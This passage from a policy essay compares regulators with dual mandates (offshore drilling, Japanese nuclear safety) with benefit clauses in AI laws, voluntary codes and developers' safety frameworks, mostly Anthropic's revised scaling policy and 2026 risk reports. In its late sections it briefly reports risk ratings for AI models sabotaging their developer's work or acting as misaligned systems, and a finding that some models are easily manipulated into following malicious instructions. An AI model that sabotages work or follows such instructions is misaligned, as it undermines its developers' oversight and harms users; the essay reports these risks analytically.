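Salazar announced the break-up on 19 May 2010, a month after the explosion, when investigations of its causes had barely begun. Revenue collection moved to a new office that October. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety.

The results of the split were mixed at best. In 2016 Congress's auditors found that the safety bureau had made limited progress in improving its investigations and still used procedures from before the disaster. In 2019 the bureau relaxed some of the well-control rules it had adopted in 2016. It had no leasing to protect, so this supports Carrigan's emphasis on political pressure. There has been no other spill as large as Deepwater Horizon, but there had been none under the Service before 2010 either, so this is little help in judging the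 split.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reunited the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated management and the extra work of coordinating the bureaus, much like the complaints Watt's supporters made in 1982. It also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Existing safety rules stay in force, and the new agency's director must report within a year on what the agency has done to improve safety and inspections.

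The order keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. But if Carrigan is right, the department has rejoined the two functions that were close enough to conflict, while keeping apart two that had little influence on each other. The department argues that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed the companies' operational failures rather than the Service's organisation. But catching such failures is a large part of a regulator's job, so a better-organised regulator might still have prevented the disaster.

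The environmental campaign group NRDC objects in its statement *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the merger reverses a reform meant to remove dangerous conflicts of interest. Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation two days before Burgum signed the order.

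The merged agency's first months offer some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. In August it proposed easing the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the Trump administration's second attempt to do so (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The first came in 2020, when leasing and safety belonged to separate bureaus, so the merger can't explain the policy. Later that month the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced a move to Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had cemented the well that blew out in 2010. His move, too, raises a concern about capture rather than about the merger.

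Other changes will make the merger's effects hard to isolate. Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that the department plans to cut the agency's staff and budget while expanding oil leasing and starting an offshore mining industry. If inspections decline, the cause may be a shortage of inspectors rather than the return of a dual mandate.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

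Japan's arrangement differed from that of the Minerals Management Service. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated safety, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency's staff could therefore have a clear safety mission and still answer to a minister who wanted more reactors.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the regulators and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power to the plant. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. Housing the regulator in the ministry that promoted nuclear power probably encouraged the collusion, but the company also had its own reasons to resist expensive changes, and its experts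 knew more about the plant than the regulators did.

Carrigan recounts that, five months after the accident, the government announced it would move nuclear safety to the Environment Ministry. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 as an independent commission attached to that ministry. Most of its early staff came from the old agency, but it set much stricter standards and required operators to meet them before restarting their reactors. In November 2024, the authority formally refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was the first refusal under the new standards.

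The new authority's strictness can't all be due to its independence. After Fukushima, many Japanese people opposed restarting reactors, and any regulator would have found it hard to be lenient. Independence also didn't guarantee the authority control over every decision. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the law the authority enforces to one administered by the industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the accompanying safety rules. The authority still checks whether ageing reactors are safe, but the ministry now decides whether they may run for more than 60 years.

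## Benefit clauses in AI laws and voluntary codes

Dual mandates make an agency responsible for both promoting benefits and reducing risks, whereas the main AI laws and voluntary codes mostly place both duties on companies. A developer may therefore promise in the same document to test its models for dangerous abilities and to use them against cancer. None of these texts allows a developer to break a risk obligation because its model would do enough good. But some set no firm limit on risk, and others let the developer decide where the limit lies, so benefits can still influence how much risk is accepted, though less visibly.

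### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the promises under safety, security and trust. The eighth promise is to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges", such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats. The companies also agreed to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand AI.

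The promise to deploy AI for good causes is separate from the promises on testing and security, so a company that skipped a test could not cite the deployment promise as an exception. However, the commitments contain no risk limit. A company has to test a major new model and publish a report on it, but no test result would require it to hold the model back. The introduction mentions companies' duty to "make sure their products are safe" before release but does not define "safe".

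The promise on testing comes closest to including an exception. It lists cyber capabilities among the risks to examine, then adds that they could help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A developer whose model was good at breaking into computers could cite those words to justify keeping that ability. As with Project Glasswing, the benefit is itself a reduction in harm.

The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained. They were never easy to enforce, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) notes that they do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

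### The G7 code and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023, the G7 countries published a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Action 9 is to "prioritize the development of advanced AI systems to address the world's greatest challenges", notably climate change, health and education. Action 8 is also to prioritize research on reducing risks and investment in safeguards. A company with one team of engineers would have two priorities and no rule for choosing between them. Action 9 is therefore closer than the White House promise to making benefits a duty equal to safety, and more likely to take effort away from safety work.

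Under the code's introduction, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It makes no exception for useful systems, so a system's usefulness would be a poor excuse for a dangerous release. But the code does not define "substantial". Developers must also ensure that their systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", and people often judge whether a risk is reasonable by what they would gain from taking it.

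The Seoul commitments of May 2024 include a much clearer limit. Each company must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). It must not develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The UK government presented this promise as one of the summit's main achievements.

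The benefit clause comes at the end of a list of best practices that closely follows the eight White House promises. Like the White House version, it is a separate promise to use AI to address great challenges, and it makes no exception to the ban on exceeding the thresholds. A company would break the commitments if it released a model above its own threshold, even to speed up cancer research.

However, each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so a company that expected enormous benefits could set them high. Koessler and colleagues would accept benefits as a consideration in setting thresholds. The commitments at least require the company to explain how it decided, and an honest explanation should show any weight it gave to benefits.

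### Purposes and duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines benefit promotion and risk mitigation in one sentence of its first article. According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, the law's purpose is to improve the internal market, support innovation and encourage people to adopt trustworthy, "human-centric" AI, while giving health, safety and fundamental rights "a high level of protection". EU legislation from June 2026 restates these aims in its opening paragraph (Council of the EU, 2026).

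The legal effect of a benefit clause depends on where it appears. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which legislators give their reasons. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1998, in a case about cattle breeding, that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. Judges use them mainly to interpret unclear wording. A purpose article, such as Article 1, is part of the binding text and carries more weight in interpretation, but a company cannot violate it because it imposes no duties. An operative duty requires a particular actor to do something, and a regulator can punish the actor for failing to comply.

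Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Suppose a provider skipped the assessment so that hospitals could have its model sooner, and defended itself by citing Article 1's aim of promoting uptake. A court would almost certainly reject this defence because Article 55 explicitly requires an assessment. Article 1 could influence a dispute over how much mitigation was enough, but the regulator could quote "a high level of protection" as easily as the provider could quote "supporting innovation".

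The recitals give protection slightly more prominence than Article 1 does. *Recital 1*, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, lists protecting people from AI's harmful effects as an aim in its own right, whereas Article 1 makes it a condition on the aims of improving the market and promoting uptake. It is hard to imagine this difference deciding a case.

The Act also contains an exception based on benefits, though not for general-purpose models as such. Companies must normally complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they sell a high-risk AI system. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system onto the market before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the substantive safety requirements, and the company must still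 finish the assessment.

### Acceptable risk in the EU code of practice

Article 55 does not specify how much systemic risk is too much. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and civil society. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" and assume that only about five to 15 companies will have systemic-risk duties. Those companies must meet the Act's duties but can do so without following the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, for instance by recalling a model.

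The code asks companies to take four steps before they put a model on the market:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be.
3. Compare the results with acceptance criteria that the company has already written down, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards.
4. If the risk is too high, add safeguards and repeat the process.

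A company may go ahead only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". It must then give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company does not have to consider benefits at any of these steps.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what the criteria might look like. One criterion is whether a model can solve half of a set of hacking problems that would each take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. METR says it does not consider the example's safeguards sufficient to make the risks acceptable.

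The code's objectives repeat the AI Act's double purpose, including the aim of promoting uptake. But a recital directs readers to interpret every commitment "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". In a dispute over an unclear measure, a company would therefore find it hard to use the uptake aim to argue for a lenient reading.

Benefits have a more limited role in the choice of safeguards. Another recital encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Suppose a company could block all questions about viruses or only those that would help someone make a weapon. If both filters made the risk acceptable, the recital would favour the narrower one. If only the broad filter did, the company would have to use it or withhold the model, as a limit-first rule requires.

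The code has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, because companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. It limits this freedom by requiring measurable risk levels for the main dangers and a justification that the AI Office can read. A company could still set a permissive limit because it expected great benefits, then justify the limit without mentioning those benefits.

### California's separation of duties within one act

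California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, deals with benefits and risks in separate parts. One part requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Another creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support research in the public interest and give more people access to computing power. That part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

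The state therefore has the duty to spread benefits, while the risk obligations fall mainly on companies. A developer that broke its own framework could not cite CalCompute in its defence. The benefit provisions are also unlikely to dilute risk oversight, because the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the CalCompute consortium belongs to a different agency. The act's opening findings mention AI's potential in areas such as medicine and wildfire forecasting, but like EU recitals, they impose no duties.

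A benefit clause in a company's own framework could still affect how the act works. METR notes that the act requires a developer to describe its approach to several subjects, including "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". But the act does not set a maximum level of risk. If the framework allowed greater risk in return for large enough benefits, a release on those grounds might comply with the framework and therefore with the duty to follow it.

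Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. According to Anthropic, its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. This separation should make it harder for the company to use a benefit clause in the voluntary policy to excuse a breach of the compliance framework.

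### What companies report

Companies' reports on their commitments give some idea of how they use benefit clauses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public reporting scheme for the G7 code. Only four of the scheme's 39 questions are in the section on advancing human and global interests, and most of the others concern risk, security or transparency.

Anthropic's April report (Anthropic, 2025) contains little detail on benefits or risks. All four answers about benefits refer readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices, and so do most of the answers about risk. One answer combines the two. When the OECD asked how the company had built risk management into its governance, Anthropic replied in part that it develops frontier models to conduct safety research and to release commercial models "that are beneficial and useful to society".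 This is a general defence of building such models, and Anthropic did not use it to justify a particular risk.

By July 2026 the hub contained much more on both subjects. On benefits, it described a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility, and an initial $150 million for a programme to train 1,000 people and place them with nonprofits for a year. On risk, it listed outside testers, a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and controls that require two people to approve access to models.

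The page gives sums of money for several benefit programmes but none for safety testing or security. Detailed test results appear in other documents, so this omission does not show that Anthropic cares less about safety. But a reader could not tell from the page whether benefit programmes were taking money or staff from safety work. Some entries under public benefit are also commercial products, such as a version of Claude for small businesses.

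Anthropic lists the commitments that each part of the page is meant to address. It links the benefit programmes to the G7 code and a separate Seoul business pledge, but not to the Seoul safety commitments, which also include a promise about great challenges. Anthropic evidently treats the safety commitments as mainly about risk.

When Wang and colleagues examined the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments, eight had published material on the commitments or discussed how they were meeting them. The researchers disagreed with some of the companies' claims. Meta, for example, counted its public documents as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce took credit for paying people who report security flaws, without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Both overstated how well they had met risk obligations, and neither claimed that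 benefits excused a shortfall.

### Scores on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues also provide the best available comparison of how well companies kept the two kinds of promise. They scored companies on thirty indicators covering all eight promises, and gave a point only if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

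| Promise | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

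The companies kept the benefit promise more fully than the promise to protect model weights, and about as fully as the promises on testing and on rewarding people who report flaws. The paper's introduction gives an average of 17% for protecting weights and lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but its table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies with zero. The average for the benefit promise is higher than both figures.

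The average of 35% for the benefit promise combines very different results on its indicators. Nine of the sixteen companies earned the point for supporting work on great challenges and eight earned the one for education and training, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Without that last indicator, the average rises to 53%. The researchers were fairly strict about the point for great challenges, counting only work done mainly for public benefit. Amazon missed it because its work with drug developers and energy companies was commercial.

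The gap in favour of benefits may partly reflect what companies choose to publish, since they have good reason to publicise a cancer project but may keep their defences against theft private. Some promises were also a poor fit for certain companies, as several signatories did little model development and had few weights to protect. Labelling was at the top of the table, but companies without audio or image models received full marks for it. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

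The scores offer little support for the idea that work on benefits displaces work on safety. Six companies tied for the highest score on the benefit promise, 67%. They averaged 44% on testing, compared with 30% for the other ten, and also scored slightly higher on protecting weights. Large companies can afford to do more of everything, so this doesn't show that the two kinds of work help each other. Individual companies varied widely. IBM and Salesforce scored 67% on benefits and zero on testing, while Anthropic scored zero on benefits and 100% on testing.

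The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies that already had education programmes could report them as evidence of compliance, and the researchers did not know what the companies would have done otherwise. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to publish it.

### The renamed US safety institute

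The US AI Safety Institute is a test case for what happens when a government changes an organisation's purpose. The Biden administration set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that develops measurements and technical standards. Its stated goals in 2024 were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices and support others working on them. It could not block a release and relied on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing non-public information with the government.

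In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included defending American companies against what the administration considered unnecessary foreign regulation and serving as the industry's main contact for government testing. CAISI was still supposed to test models for dangerous abilities, but its new description concentrated on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess AI systems from rival countries.

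The centre continued testing models under its new name. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American models and were much easier to manipulate into following malicious instructions. This served both of the centre's purposes by warning users about a security problem and making American products look better. The centre also found weaknesses in American products, including security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed CAISI among the independent organisations that tested its models.

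The new purpose has not ended safety testing, but it may have changed which risks the government looks for. The new description emphasises cyberattacks much more than harms such as discrimination. The change came with a new administration that had different priorities, so the centre's work might have shifted the same way under its old name. CAISI cannot forbid a release, so it makes no approval decisions in which benefits could be used to excuse risks. Dilution of its safety work would be easier to detect if the centre published its staffing, the number of models it tests and the findings it shares privately with companies.

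## Benefits in AI developers' own safety frameworks

The main AI laws and codes largely leave companies to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so the wording of each company's own framework matters a great deal. Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mentioned benefits mainly to explain why they build AI. Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

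### Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta said it considered benefits as well as risks, but its rules for acting on an assessment concerned only risk. Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe Meta could not prevent. It would withhold a model that gave significant help towards such a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Benefits could still influence what Meta's managers counted as "significant". Meta replaced this framework with a second version in 2026.

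The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also mentions benefits in its introduction but not in its rule for releasing models. Before release, a model that could make severe harm much easier must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and a large benefit cannot replace a missing safeguard. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, but this exception does not depend on how useful OpenAI's model is. Such rules can delay a product. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

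The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows a model with a dangerous capability to be released only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Benefits are not part of that test, though the word "acceptable" is broad enough for the body to consider them. The company also presents many of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic rebuilt its policy around a similar idea in 2026.

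### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was close to a limit-first rule. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". The policy listed capability thresholds, such as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and matched them with safeguards. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If it then could not provide the safeguards or an adequate temporary substitute, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

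Benefits had two roles in that policy, both of which suit a limit-first rule. Anthropic weighed the risks and benefits of frontier AI when it chose the required safeguards. When several temporary safeguards met the safety criteria, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least.

A footnote weakened this limit by allowing Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how this exception expanded. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any rival about to pass a threshold without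 similar safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement, keeping its existing safeguards but dropping the commitment to pause. It now publishes regular Risk Reports. Each must include a risk-benefit determination explaining whether, and if so why, the company believes its risks are "justified by corresponding benefits".

This is a duty to explain, which is weaker than a balancing test. Anthropic does not promise to stop if its determination is negative, though a company that published such a finding and continued would struggle to defend itself. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy does not require a pause.

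Some firm commitments remain. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous questions, checks on users who get exemptions, and security against theft. It will also delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

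Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The table draws on the policy's changelog and the version log on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Drops the pause commitment and introduces Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated research, and confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
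| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the automated research threshold again, and guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

None of the logged changes alters the risk-benefit determination.

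### Why Anthropic gave up its unilateral limit

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and to "advance the public benefit". Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

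Most of this argument is about risk, so even a document that didn't cover benefits could include it. Suppose a pause at Anthropic removes one unit of expected harm, and its customers move to a rival with poor safeguards. The pause increases total risk if their use of the rival's models adds two units of harm, and reduces it if their use adds only half a unit. Anthropic has no reliable way to measure the net effect in advance, and it would lose revenue if it concluded that the pause would help.

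Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. The thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence of high risk either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Governments had done less than it had hoped. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that later thresholds seemed to require. The research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

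Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Koessler and colleagues raised the same objection to fixed limits in general. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

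The old limit did affect Anthropic's behavior. The company credits it with the development of more accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse. In May 2025 it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that any model needed them, and it says the cost was reasonable. So Anthropic kept to the limit while it was affordable and removed the stricter requirements before they became expensive.

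### The use of marginal risk

Once a company stops promising an absolute level of safety, it has more reason to argue from marginal risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed, and this can happen even when each company's figures are accurate. Suppose an attacker tries every available model, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving him what he needs. With one model on the market, he succeeds 10% of the time. With five, he succeeds 41% of the time, although the fifth model adds less than seven percentage points. With ten, he succeeds 65% of the time, but the tenth adds less than four points, so each new developer can truthfully claim a smaller marginal risk than the last.

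Anthropic has written some protection against this into its policy. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the total is small. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish four further things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
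- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

A company in this position can combine arguments about marginal risk and benefits. Competitors make the harm it adds look small, and it can count the hope of influencing them as a benefit. Both arguments become stronger as the rest of the industry becomes less careful.

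Anthropic did not need to argue this way in February, because it judged the risk in each of its main categories to be low. This applied both to the risk its own models added and to the risk from an industry in which every developer had similar models and practices.

### Who makes the determination

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should continue. They send their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Normally neither the board nor the trust has to approve the report.

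Both must approve it explicitly when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic has no matching rule for benefits. If the company judged a risk to be substantial but concluded that the benefits were worth it, without appealing to what competitors were doing, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the report by themselves. This is the weakest point in the procedure for anyone worried that benefits will be used as cover for taking risks. Supporters of deciding safety first would prefer that different people decide about risk and benefit, but Anthropic has not separated these decisions, since the chief executive also runs the business.

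A rule requiring board approval whenever benefits play a major role would be easy to add. Williams and Freund suggest a similar rule, requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They also suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety goals, which would help outsiders check for dilution. Anthropic came closer to this in version 2.2 by estimating that its ASL-3 security would take roughly 5–10% of its employees, but version 3.4 contains no such estimate.

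Outside review covers benefits only indirectly. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any of its "key claims", and how the company could reduce the risks further. They must also examine what the company has redacted. The list does not include the risk-benefit determination, but nothing in the policy forbids a reviewer from treating it as a key claim.

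But Anthropic chooses reviewers for their knowledge of dangerous capabilities and of how tests for those capabilities can mislead. That expertise would not help them much in judging whether Claude speeds up genetics research or whether the company's lobbying has made other developers safer.

Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Changes to that threshold therefore affect when a review is required. Under version 3.4, a model has not crossed the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic says it is running pilot reviews before they are required. The trust can request a review at any time, but it had not requested one for the August report.

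### Benefits claimed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February with version 3.0, counts only "differential impacts", meaning benefits beyond those that the AI industry would provide anyway. Useful work done with Claude therefore counts for little if the customer could have done the same work with a rival's model.

Some of the benefits come from people using the models, and others come from Anthropic's position as one of the leading developers. The table's August column relies on a summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report.

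| Source of the benefit | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People using the models | Discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits; special support for users with social aims; scientific tools that over 10,000 scientists had used in 28 days | Work on beneficial deployments; the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing |
| Anthropic's place at the frontier | Safety methods that others can copy; advice to governments; data on AI's economic effects; research on how models misbehave | Support for safety laws; refusing some surveillance and weapons uses; safeguards; work on models' character, alignment and welfare; publishing risks; work on job losses |

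Much of the frontier group is risk reduction. Anthropic developed ways to make models harder to misuse, published many of them, and hopes that other companies will adopt them. These methods and the software repairs in Project Glasswing could count even in a document that dealt only with risk, but cheaper software for charities and faster genetics research could not.

Anthropic argues that it has to be a competitive developer to do this work well. Others can invent a safety technique, but a leading company can find out what it costs to run in a real product and lower that cost enough for rivals and regulators to take it seriously. The argument is plausible for filters that have to run on millions of conversations, but less convincing for research on older or smaller models, which universities and nonprofits also do.

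The benefits of being at the frontier are also a poor guide to individual decisions. Suppose Anthropic is choosing between releasing a model now and testing it for two more months. Its ability to advise governments is a reason to release now only if waiting would make it lose its position at the frontier. Otherwise, it can advise them either way. The argument that a release keeps Anthropic at the frontier could also support releasing almost any competitive model, whether safe or dangerous.

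Anthropic weighs these benefits against a downside it cannot estimate. Its work may help other developers build powerful systems sooner, because they can train on its models' output, copy its ideas or attract investors by pointing to its success. Faster progress leaves less time for research and regulation. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring about advanced AI before computing hardware becomes even more plentiful. Anthropic does not claim to know whether faster progress is good or bad overall.

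The determination is one paragraph long. Anthropic finds the risks low, repeats that acceleration is a difficult caveat, and concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company able to carry out "potentially beneficial activities". Anthropic does not quantify the risks or the benefits. It also judges its activities as a whole, so the determination does not justify releasing any particular model. Anthropic expected the discussion of benefits to become "more load-bearing if and when risks rise", and said it might then give more detail.

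Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic gave benefits a more specific role. It had not extended its strongest filters to every use that might help experts design novel biological weapons. It explained that wider filters could do serious harm by slowing useful research in the life sciences, and it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would justify that harm. It did not think Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could give experts much help with such weapons, so leaving the filters as they were may have been harmless.

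Anthropic's later actions suggest that this passage was not the start of dilution, although a critic could reasonably read it that way because it treats the value of research as a reason not to strengthen a safeguard. By version 3.4, Anthropic had committed to cover a wider range of uses once a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, describes the filters on its later and more capable Claude Mythos 5 as "draconian" on anything biological.

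### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's own ratings of the risks did rise. It published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February it had rated the risk of a model sabotaging its work as very low but not negligible. In August it rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act in ways their developers would object to, as low. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's arguments alone pointed to very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

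Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, though the company did not believe the speed had doubled.

Anthropic again found that continuing its work passed a cost-benefit test, though its list of benefits put more emphasis on the company's conduct than before. Supporting a safety law or refusing to allow a use in weapons may well do good, but neither depends on releasing a particular model. Anthropic's influence over such questions may come partly from its commercial success, in which case the argument again depends on the value of staying at the frontier.

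The report also revealed Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic system that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reports that staff use it heavily for programming, autonomous tasks and generating data, and that Anthropic has no current plans to release it. Customers, charities and outside scientists therefore get no direct benefit from it. Almost any case for running Model 2 has to rest on benefits to Anthropic's own research and competitive position, which are the benefits outsiders are least able to check.

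Other disclosures cast doubt on the estimates of harm. For about eleven months, 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 contractors ran without the biological filters. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so that period almost certainly included February 2026, when it relied on those filters to rate the risk of biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It still considered the biological risk low in August. There is no sign that any contractor tried to build a weapon, but the February rating was based on a safeguard that was not working everywhere. Such a mistake would undermine a risk limit as easily as a comparison of risks and benefits.

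### Whether a risk limit would have given a different answer

The best way to check whether Anthropic used benefits as an excuse for its decisions is to ask whether it could have made the same decisions under a rule that ignored benefits. Version 2.2 is a convenient comparison because Anthropic was still using it two weeks before the February report appeared.

On 10 February Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher and so had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The evidence was thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of Anthropic's tests were no longer hard enough for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It then argued from that finding that the risk of its models automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic had conceded that ruling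 out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The staff surveyed may know the model very well, but they work for a company that would prefer to find that the threshold had not been crossed.

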